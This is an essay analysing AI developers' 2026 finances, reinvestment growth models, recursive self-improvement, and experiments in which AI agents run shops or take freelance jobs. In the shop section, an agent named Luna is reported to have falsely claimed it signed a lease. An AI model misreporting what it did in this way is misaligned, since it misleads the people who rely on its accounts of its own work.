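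One quarter's results also don't reliably predict the next quarter's. From the first quarter to the second, revenue grew 145 percent and compute costs grew by about two-thirds. At those rates, third-quarter revenue would have been $28 billion and compute costs about $9.3 billion. Actual compute costs were close to that projection, so most of the change came from slower revenue growth. Anthropic says it had too little compute to meet demand, but that cannot fully explain why revenue grew only 47 percent while compute costs grew 77 percent. The extra compute was more expensive, and some of it may have gone to research.

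Compute costs must grow more slowly than revenue for Anthropic's accounts to improve. If both grew at the same rate, compute would stay at 58 percent of revenue and leave an operating margin of about 8 percent. If revenue kept growing 47 percent a quarter while compute costs grew 30 percent a quarter, compute would fall to 36 percent of revenue within a year. Anthropic could move towards this by replacing short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity or by shifting chips from research to serving customers.

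October's figures suggest that revenue growth did not slow further. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during the month. At that pace, it would grow about 48 percent over a quarter. But Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute soon, so the cost problem may continue.

### What the commitment totals count

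Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to pay range from $441 billion to $900.9 billion. They grew partly because the company disclosed more with each version of its prospectus and partly because journalists counted different things.

| Published in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion | Minimum expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
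| 26 October | About $637 billion | Compute contracts with seven named suppliers |
| 27 October | $441 billion | The 70 percent of such contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, based on a total of $630 billion |
| 26 October | About $800 billion | The most that the disclosed arrangements could cost, including optional spending |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
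| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

The $441 billion is Tully's figure, and the $637 billion comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch cite a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that such tallies combine firm commitments with potential spending, so they do not measure fixed liabilities.

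The $900.9 billion is the best figure for the whole obligation because it is the company's own and the latest. It excludes another $150–175 billion that could fall due under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Readers can easily underestimate the total if they rely on the prospectus's table of contractual obligations, which contains only about $320 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

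The $441 billion covers only some of the contracts, so subtracting it from $900.9 billion does not show how much Anthropic could avoid paying. The contracts' terms differ widely. Anthropic can leave one SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while its Amazon agreement runs until 2036.

The dates matter more than the total. Free Press Journal describes the $518 billion as spending for the coming year, which is more than seven times what is actually due. NDTV Profit's figures give this schedule:

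| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, mostly by 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

The $70.7 billion is twice Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over the previous twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and 87 percent of October's annualized revenue. If other costs remain at a third of revenue, Anthropic needs about $106 billion in revenue during the year to cover those costs and the $70.7 billion. Revenue growth of 18 or 19 percent a quarter, less than half the latest rate, would be enough. If revenue stayed at October's pace, the company would be about $17 billion short and could pay the difference from its cash.

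The compute bill will probably be higher than $70.7 billion because Anthropic also rents compute at short notice, and such rentals made up half of its third-quarter bill. But some of the committed money may pay for equipment, and the accounts would spread its price over several years.

From late 2027 to 2030, the compute Anthropic has already ordered will cost an average of $117 billion a year. Covering that would require about $175 billion of annual revenue, just over twice October's run rate, and faster growth would need more revenue or more outside money. These comparisons become outdated quickly as revenue grows. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year, more than twice its second-quarter revenue pace. By October, that annual cost was about 1.3 times the run rate.

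### The November share sale

Anthropic first planned to sell 801 million new shares and its founders another 24 million, at $70 to $78 each, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The company then raised both the price and the size of the sale.

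Reports of the proceeds differ because the sale had several parts. The main offering of 980 million shares at $83 raised $81.3 billion. Another 147 million shares, which the banks had an option to buy, brought the total to $93.5 billion. Business partners such as Nvidia and Google were to buy a further $26 billion of shares privately. After fees and the roughly $2 billion that went to the founders, Anthropic's proceeds from all these sales are about $117 billion.

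The sale brings Anthropic's cash to nearly $250 billion, assuming the $131.7 billion it held in June changed little over the summer. That is more than half of everything due by the end of 2030. Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt at the end of September, so it could probably borrow as well.

The conflicting valuations mostly come from different share counts and dates:

| Valuation | Date in 2026 | Basis |
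|---|---|---|
| $965 billion | May | Private funding round |
| Up to $2 trillion | Early October | Prospective buyers' estimate of fair value |
| $1.02 trillion | 10 November | $78 a share, existing and newly sold shares |
| $1.1 trillion | 18 November | $83 a share, existing and newly sold shares |
| $1.5 trillion | 18 November | $83 a share, fully diluted |
| $1.3 trillion | 19 November | $97.17 closing price, existing and newly sold shares |
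| $1.8 trillion | 19 November | $97.17 closing price, fully diluted |

A fully diluted count adds shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as stock options and restricted stock for employees. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports both of the 18 November valuations, which imply about 13 billion shares without these additions and 18 billion with them, so both are correct. The Paypers also reports that the value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, when the shares reached $115. The $2 trillion figure must be fully diluted too.

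The diluted figure is more useful for judging how much growth investors expect, because employees will eventually receive most of those shares. At $1.5 trillion, investors paid about 18 times the October run rate. Anthropic sold roughly 8 percent of the company for enough to pay the coming year's commitments and have about $46 billion left.

### OpenAI's revenue and cash burn

OpenAI does not publish full accounts, so its figures come from press reports and its statements to investors. Press reports put its second-quarter revenue at about $6.7 billion, or 58 percent of Anthropic's. According to The Paypers, OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion after the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model.

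Axios had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, citing unnamed sources. The higher figure apparently includes sales that partners make and then share with OpenAI. It is separate from OpenAI's forecast to investors that annualized revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026. By early December, the reported two months of flat revenue had made that forecast look hard to meet.

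Anthropic records its partners' fees as a marketing expense, which suggests that its revenue includes the full price customers pay when they buy through those partners. Its $81 billion run rate may therefore be more comparable to OpenAI's $70 billion figure than to the $50 billion one.

OpenAI's cash position is clearly weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026 and about $278 billion by 2030. Cash burn is negative free cash flow, whereas Anthropic had positive free cash flow of $3.4 billion in the first half of the year. Even with $50 billion of revenue, OpenAI would burn 90 cents in 2026 for each dollar it takes in.

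OpenAI held more than $130 billion at the end of September, less than half of the cash it is expected to burn by 2030. It would need roughly another $100–150 billion, depending on how much of that burn falls in 2026, and investors had already forced it to reduce its latest funding round. Money could therefore limit OpenAI years before it limits Anthropic, even though both sell similar products to many of the same customers.

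### Whether the profit could last

Anthropic's qualifying existing customers spent about nine times as much in the September quarter as a year earlier, according to Observer, although the measure leaves out fixed-price consumer plans. That pace cannot last long, because another ninefold rise would take the run rate to about $730 billion.

Some customers doubt that AI is worth what they pay for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent in the quarter after the survey, so these doubts had not yet led to a general cut in spending. Customers could cut spending quickly, however, because 79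 percent of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage and many customers have no long-term contract.

Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two customers supplied nearly that much. Losing an average top-five customer would still reduce revenue by 5 percent, and Anthropic would still owe most of its compute bill. It could replace the lost sales fairly easily as long as other customers are waiting for capacity.

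Another 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, about $2 billion so far, came from customers who broke its rules. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests these customers probably include other AI developers training models on Claude's answers. If so, Anthropic is earning money from companies using its models to become cheaper competitors, and enforcing its rules would cost it revenue.

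Price competition threatens developers' revenue more than the loss of any one customer does. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a fixed level of capability has been falling at least 5-fold a year. If that continues, a customer whose needs stay the same could pay a fifth as much next year, and a developer would keep its revenue only if customers did more work with AI or moved to stronger models. At the software company Vercel, the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, rose 59 percent in July while spending rose 37 percent, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The average price per token fell about 14 percent, but higher use more than made up for it.

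Lower prices do not reduce profit if costs fall equally fast. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5 while preserving its margins. Customers would have to run about 67 percent more tasks to keep revenue from that work unchanged. Anthropic's run rate kept rising in October, after the cut, which suggests demand can respond strongly. OpenAI has also reduced prices for its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts are possible.

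Anthropic and OpenAI share most of the business market, which could help them keep prices up. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of US enterprise spending on language model APIs and OpenAI 31 percent, Observer reports. But today's prices also depend on scarce compute, because a developer that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to undercut a rival.

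Both companies would have that reason if the capacity they have ordered arrived faster than demand grew. Each would owe most of the rent whether or not it used the chips, so it would gain from any sale that covered the small extra cost of serving the customer. Prices could then fall well below the full cost of compute and stay there until demand caught up. If Anthropic had charged 20 percent less in the third quarter of 2026 for the same volume of sales, its operating loss would have been nearly $4 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

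## Testing whether the AI industry's growth could finance itself

Even when a developer covers its costs, the industry finances itself only if revenue from customers also pays for the next round of chips. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of revenue to compute, that revenue would not quite have been enough to replace the compute that wore out. If outside funding stopped, falling chip prices could bring growth back, but for several years it would be much slower than it is now.

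### A model of reinvestment

Suppose that an industry's yearly revenue depends only on C, its stock of compute:

revenue = a·C^β

Here a sets the overall level, and β is the percentage by which revenue rises when compute rises by 1 percent. The industry spends a share s of its revenue on new compute at a price p per unit, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. Dividing the yearly purchases by the existing stock and subtracting wear gives:

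growth of C = s·a·C^(β−1) ÷ p − δ

If β is above 1, twice the compute brings in more than twice the revenue. Purchases then grow faster than the stock of compute, and growth accelerates. If β is below 1, each round of purchases is a smaller fraction of the stock than the last, and growth slows until the industry only replaces what wears out. Even with β above 1, the stock shrinks if the first purchases don't replace what wears out, and revenue then shrinks even faster.

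Falling prices can keep an industry growing when β is below 1. Revenue per unit of compute falls at (1 − β) times the growth rate of compute. When the price of compute falls equally fast, purchases remain a constant fraction of the stock, so:

long-run growth = rate of price fall ÷ (1 − β)

If a dollar buys 2.2 times as much compute every two years, the price of compute falls at a continuous rate of ln 2.2 ÷ 2, or 0.39 a year. With β at 0.5, compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.79, or about 2.2-fold a year. Revenue grows 1.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before.

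| β | Compute growth a year | Revenue growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5-fold | None |
| 0.3 | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 7.2-fold | 4.8-fold |

The long-run growth rate does not depend on s, a or δ. If the industry spends more of its revenue on compute, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to the same rate, with a larger stock of compute.

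### Putting numbers into the model

OpenAI's revenue rose tenfold from 2023 to 2025 while its compute, measured in gigawatts, rose 9.5-fold, which suggests that β, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, was about 1. But operations per gigawatt also increased. If they rose 2.2-fold, in line with price-performance, compute rose about 21-fold and β was about 0.76. Even that is probably too high, because it attributes all the revenue growth to compute, when better methods and other factors also attracted customers in those years.

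A second estimate of β is much lower. Tenfold more training compute is worth about eight months of progress, and OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled every eight months. If better models caused all of that growth, ten times the compute would double revenue, and β would be 0.3. The estimate leaves out the revenue that extra chips bring in by serving more customers. The two estimates imply long-run growth of 1.8-fold to 5-fold a year.

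A single company's accounts are a poor guide to β. The same method applied to Anthropic's revenue and compute bills gives about 1.8 for its second quarter of 2026 and 0.7 for its third. A company can also win customers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do.

The starting level of revenue matters as much as β. OpenAI's revenue is $10 billion a year per gigawatt of compute, and Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, so a year's revenue can buy only 26 percent of the existing stock. Compute depreciates by about 30 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI and the world economy affect each other. An industry with OpenAI's ratio would therefore have a compute stock that shrank by about 4 percent a year, even if it spent all its revenue on compute.

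However, prices would keep falling, so each year's revenue would buy more. The next table shows the yearly growth rate of compute at each point, starting from OpenAI's ratio and assuming that β is 0.5 and all outside funding stops.

| Years after outside money stops | All revenue buys compute | Half of revenue buys compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4% | −16% |
| 1 | 9% | −9% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
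| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 7 | 105% | 89% |

The second column is more realistic because developers also have to pay staff and running costs. But the 30 percent includes the value old chips lose when better ones appear, and buildings last longer than chips. If only 15 percent of capacity wore out each year, an industry that spent all its revenue on compute would initially grow at 12 percent.

Anthropic's revenue also gives a better starting point, at $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If a gigawatt cost it $8.5 billion a year, its annual revenue was about $18 billion per gigawatt, enough for 18 percent growth if it spent all of that on compute. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. Outside money and the hyperscalers'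 older businesses have paid for much of the difference.

### What the model leaves out

Better algorithms let the same chips do more paid work. Suppose they make compute three times as effective each year, and customers pay for the extra work just as they would if it came from extra chips. Long-run growth in the example with β at 0.5 then rises from 2.2-fold to 6.6-fold a year. Competition would lower prices, so some of this gain would go to customers.

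Demand is limited too. Even at 1.5-fold growth a year, an industry with $100 billion of revenue would pass the present annual output of the United States within 15 years, so β would have to fall long before then.

Lead times raise the revenue the industry needs. If it pays when it orders and waits 18 months for delivery, compute can still grow 2.2-fold a year in the long run. But the industry needs more than three times as much revenue per unit of compute than without the delay, because today's orders must match a much larger future stock.

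### An economy that reinvests its output

*GATE* draws on the output of the whole world instead of AI revenue. Its equation for compute has the same form as the simple model:

yearly change in compute = investment × compute per dollar − 0.3 × compute

It also makes rapid growth expensive, because chip supply takes time to expand. If the exponent in its cost formula is 3 and the other constant is one year, buying new compute at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock costs 2.3 times the normal price. Buying at three times that rate costs 7 times the normal price.

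More compute lets AI take over more of the tasks that people now do. While some tasks still need people, the shortage of labour limits the return on extra compute. Once AI can do every task, the economy can add AI workers as it adds machines, and output grows roughly in proportion to capital, which corresponds to a β of 1. Growth then sustains itself if investment more than replaces the capital that wears out, but it need not accelerate. A user of the simulation can also add a fixed resource such as land, which slows growth again.

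Present economies are far from this condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Users of *GATE* choose how much compute full automation would take, and the simulation calculates the consequences, so it does not test whether full automation is possible.

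The simulation also leaves out lenders, shareholders and interest rates. A single imaginary planner decides how much the world should invest for the benefit of consumers, and in the basic version the planner knows how automation will unfold. The simulation therefore estimates how much investment would be worthwhile, which may be more than private companies could raise. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain whether AI can automate everything, which tends to reduce or delay investment.

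### What happens when lenders set limits

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, include the cost and availability of finance. They ask when AI capability could reach infinity in a finite time, which no real system could do but which marks growth that keeps speeding up. Their basic equation for capital K is:

yearly change in K = r·K^ζ − δ·K − χ

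The exponent ζ has the same role as β, r measures how much the industry reinvests, and χ is the cost of running AI systems. Capital can run away only if ζ is above 1 and the industry already has enough capital to outgrow its costs.

A more detailed version adds the assumptions that outside investors supply at most a fixed multiple of existing capital each year and that their money always costs something. Suppose they provide up to 50 cents a year for each dollar of capital at a cost of 8 percent, and capital wears out at 30 percent a year. Outside money can then add at most 16 percent to capital each year (0.5 × 0.92 − 0.3), before counting reinvested profit. Jafari and colleagues conclude that capital grows at most exponentially, so its growth rate cannot keep rising forever.

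This conclusion depends on the assumption that each extra dollar of capital adds less profit than the one before, which is much like assuming a β below 1. In the same model, more capable AI also raises output. If more capital makes AI more capable, profit might rise faster than capital, and the limit might not hold.

The world's compute has doubled steadily, which is consistent with exponential growth and gives no sign of a runaway. But we can't infer the value of ζ from this trend, because outside money paid for much of the growth. Even if capital were limited, capability could still run away, because better AI could speed up its own improvement on a stock of chips that grows more slowly.

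### Adding AI research to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues study that possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe each link between capability, methods, money and compute as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of the loop. With some simplifying assumptions, growth accelerates without more human researchers or other outside inputs if:

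research loop + training loop + research-spending loop > 1

In the research loop, more capable AI finds better methods, which produce more capable AI. This loop's strength accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. In the training loop, more capable AI brings in money that buys training compute and data. β describes this loop, except for revenue earned by serving more customers. In the research-spending loop, the same money buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

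Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the research loop. They assume that research effort has tripled each year and that methods have improved at the same pace, so increasing effort by some percentage improves methods by the same percentage. They find that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. The research loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by about 15 percent.

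Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Such self-reports are probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the latest value.

With the lower estimate of β, the formula gives a rough total of 1.06 if compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. The training loop contributes about 0.3 of this, the research-spending loop 0.2, and the research loop the rest. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, the research loop would fall to 0.28 and the total to about 0.8. A doubling is the top of the range of self-reported gains in METR's survey of technical workers. Current data therefore don't settle whether the combined condition is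 met. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

The industry could meet the condition without customers paying for its growth, because more capable models also attract investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment funds most of developers' spending. The loops could continue for years because investors expect future revenue, and stop when those expectations change. The condition also concerns whether growth speeds up, so an industry could meet it while its current revenue was too low to replace its chips.

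Even small amounts of automation outside AI research could matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other research sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This automation is an assumption, so the simulation does not show when AI could do all software research.

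Economists also disagree about how quickly ideas become harder to find. Many growth models assume that steady progress needs ever more research effort. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because researchers can move to new products when old ones become hard to improve. If that happens in AI research, the research loop could be stronger than the standard models imply.

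### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the source of growth

The argument predates today's AI companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, examined the returns to reinvested intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If a system can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, and the gains do not shrink too quickly, it could advance rapidly without growth in the rest of the economy.

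The economist Robin Hanson argues that growth draws on the whole economy. An AI project needs chips, electricity, tools and knowledge that many other people and firms produce. Intelligence alone cannot replace all of these, so the project's suppliers limit how far ahead it can get.

In the framework of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky's case is strongest if the research loop alone exceeds 1, and Hanson's if growth depends mainly on the loops that pass through revenue and purchases. The 2026 figures better support Hanson, since the research loop appears too weak to sustain acceleration and developers still wait for other companies' chips. But AI's contribution to research is rising quickly, so this could change.

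Later theory also gives Hanson some support. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. An economy of self-reproducing machines could still grow far faster than any in history, so their result does not support a prediction of slow growth.

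### Replacing capital with AI research

Better methods let developers get more out of the chips they already have, while better hardware helps only once someone buys new machines. AI systems that quickly found better methods would therefore reduce how much money developers had to raise.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), investment in compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together they raise effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year to keep the same pace, which is about 1.8 times as fast as now on a logarithmic scale.

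The cost of work that AI can already do falls quickly, even without extra investment. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A company that sold only today's abilities would therefore need much less capital over time, but a frontier developer needs new abilities and may spend everything it saves on larger models and more experiments.

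AI systems that do research also cost money to run. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to about $150,000 a year. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. More automation may therefore increase spending on research even if it lowers the cost of each discovery.

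NanoGPT speedruns, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provide some direct evidence on that cost. Contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup amounts to about 350 such gains and nearly $900,000 of labour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already heavily optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Both the estimate of human effort and its comparison with the AI results are uncertain, and a small model is much cheaper to experiment on than a frontier one.

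AI may first find the improvements that are easiest to reach. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but cannot reach the whole tree. Early progress can then be fast and cheap while the harder ideas still need people. If so, results from the first months of automation would overstate AI research's ability to replace capital.

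The parts of a task that AI cannot improve can also limit the saving. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each taking half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, training would still need half as much compute as before. The developer could train twice as much on its existing chips, but it would have to buy more chips to go beyond that until someone found a way to improve the other process.

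## Judging whether an AI system could pay for its own growth

To pay for its own growth, an AI system would have to earn money and spend it on more compute. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, already run a few small shops and spend from real accounts. One of these shops, a boutique in San Francisco, spent about four dollars for every dollar it took in during its first five months, including the cost of the AI.

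### Three tests of rising difficulty

An AI system passes the first test if it earns enough to cover its own running costs. It passes the second if it can also pay for more copies of itself, and the third if it can pay to develop a more capable successor.

| Test | Income | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own running | Sales and fees, after refunds | Compute, including compute spent on failed work; stock and rent; marketplace and payment fees; tax; people who check, sign or deliver |
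| More copies | What each new copy adds to total income, after any fall in prices | The same costs for the new copy, plus chips or rent paid in advance |
| A more capable successor | The surplus from all the copies | Data, experiments, failed and final training runs, research staff or AI research agents |

Anything that people provide for free counts as a cost at its market price. A system that runs on donated compute still has a human funder, even if its sales exceed its other costs.

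For a system that sells its work one job at a time, the first test comes down to a formula:

profit per job attempted = p × w × (1 − f) − c − h

Here p is the share of jobs that customers accept, w is the pay for a job and f is the share of pay lost to fees and taxes. The compute for each attempt costs c and the human help costs h, whether or not the customer accepts the result. Suppose a job pays $200, fees and taxes take 20 percent, compute costs $40 and human help costs $20. The system makes an average of $20 per attempt if customers accept half of its jobs, but loses an average of $4 if they accept 35 percent.

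### What the experiments measure

The start-up Andon Labs tests AI agents as shopkeepers. It built Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business, helped Anthropic run a real office shop in Project Vend, and opened a boutique, Andon Market. Other tests give models individual jobs. The Remote Labor Index and SWE-Lancer use real freelance work, and OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from many professions.

| Experiment | What it measures | What people supplied |
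|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Profit in a simulation | The simulated market and $500 to start |
| Project Vend | Profit of a real shop | Approval of purchases, deliveries, shelf stocking, rescue from bad deals |
| Andon Market | Cash in a real shop | $100,000, a lease, three employees and the AI bill |
| Remote Labor Index | Quality, with a price attached to each job | Instructions, files and judges |
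| SWE-Lancer | Pay that a person would have received for programming jobs | The jobs and the means of checking them |
| GDPval | Quality only | The tasks and expert graders |

Only the two real shops have paying customers. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five newer simulations in which agents run online shops or a supermarket, and notes that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed.

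### Agents as shopkeepers

The first version of the vending simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), tested whether a model could keep a simple business going. Models handled each small task easily but often did worse as the simulation went on. The second version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

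Claude Opus 4.6 turned the $500 into just over $8,000, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 5 later reached $11,182, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 therefore made about $29 a day. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year.

It is unclear how much of its own running cost Opus 5 covered. An unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists a price of $100 per million output tokens and a total output of 60–100 million tokens per run. At that price, a run would cost $6,000–10,000, nearly as much as Opus 5's whole profit. This estimate is probably much too high. The total works out to more than 16,000 tokens per message, so it probably includes text the model read as well as text it wrote.

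In Project Vend, Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in its lunchroom. The first agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models could see what they had paid for their stock and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

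The shop still needed people every day. Anthropic gave the agent no access to a payment interface, so a person approved each purchase, and staff delivered the goods and got the agents out of bad deals. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the project's premise as a business run "with no human input", which Anthropic's own account contradicts. The shop also had customers and space inside its owner's office, both of which an independent business would have to pay for.

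Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement that treated human help more realistically. Agents ran seven real vending machines, with more than $14,000 in total sales, and could pay the company a fee for restocking.

#### Andon Market's first five months

Andon Market opened in April 2026 with an agent, Luna, managing stock, prices and staff schedules. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Andon Labs put $100,000 in an account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to build a profitable business. After about five months, a little over $60,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic another $20,000 or so for running Luna, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

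If sales went back into the account, Luna spent about $60,000 to bring in $20,000. Adding the AI bill raises spending to four dollars for every dollar of sales. Luna's compute alone cost as much as the shop took in, so the shop would have failed the first test even if rent and stock had been free.

Entrepreneur says instead that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. The two reports conflict, because a shop that had lost that much would have had only $38,000 left. A balance of $62,000 would fit both, so Entrepreneur may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss.

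Luna calculated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even, Bloomberg reported, but it averaged about $130. The $500 estimate looks too low. Rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, so if half of each sale paid for stock, nothing would remain for wages. It is also unclear whether Luna's account pays for rent, stock and wages. Five months of rent would have used $37,500 of the $60,000, leaving $22,500 for stock, fittings and three employees.

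Luna's mistakes explain part of the loss. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and charged $48 for a book that regularly sells for $25. It also approved every request for time off, and the shop sometimes had to close because nobody was there. One employee told *The New York Times* that she had to manage her AI manager because it forgot things.

Andon Labs also gains publicity from the shop, which makes some of the claims about it less reliable. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and lists Luna as its owner, but Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, although the law required a human to do so, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. If he is right,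 Andon Labs may not mind much if the shop loses money. The publicity also brings in customers, so an ordinary shop run by the same agent might sell even less.

### Agents paid by the job

Digital work requires no rent or stock, so an agent should find it easier to cover its costs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work agents can do, using 240 past projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less. Agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

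The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the projects but would have earned only 1.2 percent of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991), so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported completion rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5, a difference too small to affect the conclusions.

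If the jobs Fable 5 completed paid the average price, its 15.8 percent success rate would bring in about $100 per job attempted. It could spend up to $150 on compute per project, though most projects cost less, so it may have come close to covering its compute, before fees or human help. If those jobs instead paid about $287 on average, as the jobs completed by the best agent in 2025 did, it would have brought in only $45 per attempt and almost certainly lost money.

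A freelancer would also struggle to keep clients who rejected five out of six deliveries. An agent could avoid this by sending only its good work, but models are poor judges of quality. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges accepted 8.3 percent. Even if this judge found every acceptable project, more than half of the work it approved would be unacceptable. A person can check the work fairly cheaply, since human evaluations in the original study took 11.4 minutes on average, but the business then depends on that person.

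The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. GDPval's tasks are also clearly described, and Mazeika and colleagues report that models come close to human quality on them. SWE-Lancer tests whether models could earn $1 million from real freelance programming jobs, but no client pays the model. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test to correlate with real usefulness. They warn that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are too self-contained. Such tests also miss costs such as those of finding customers and settling disputes.

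#### The price of failed attempts

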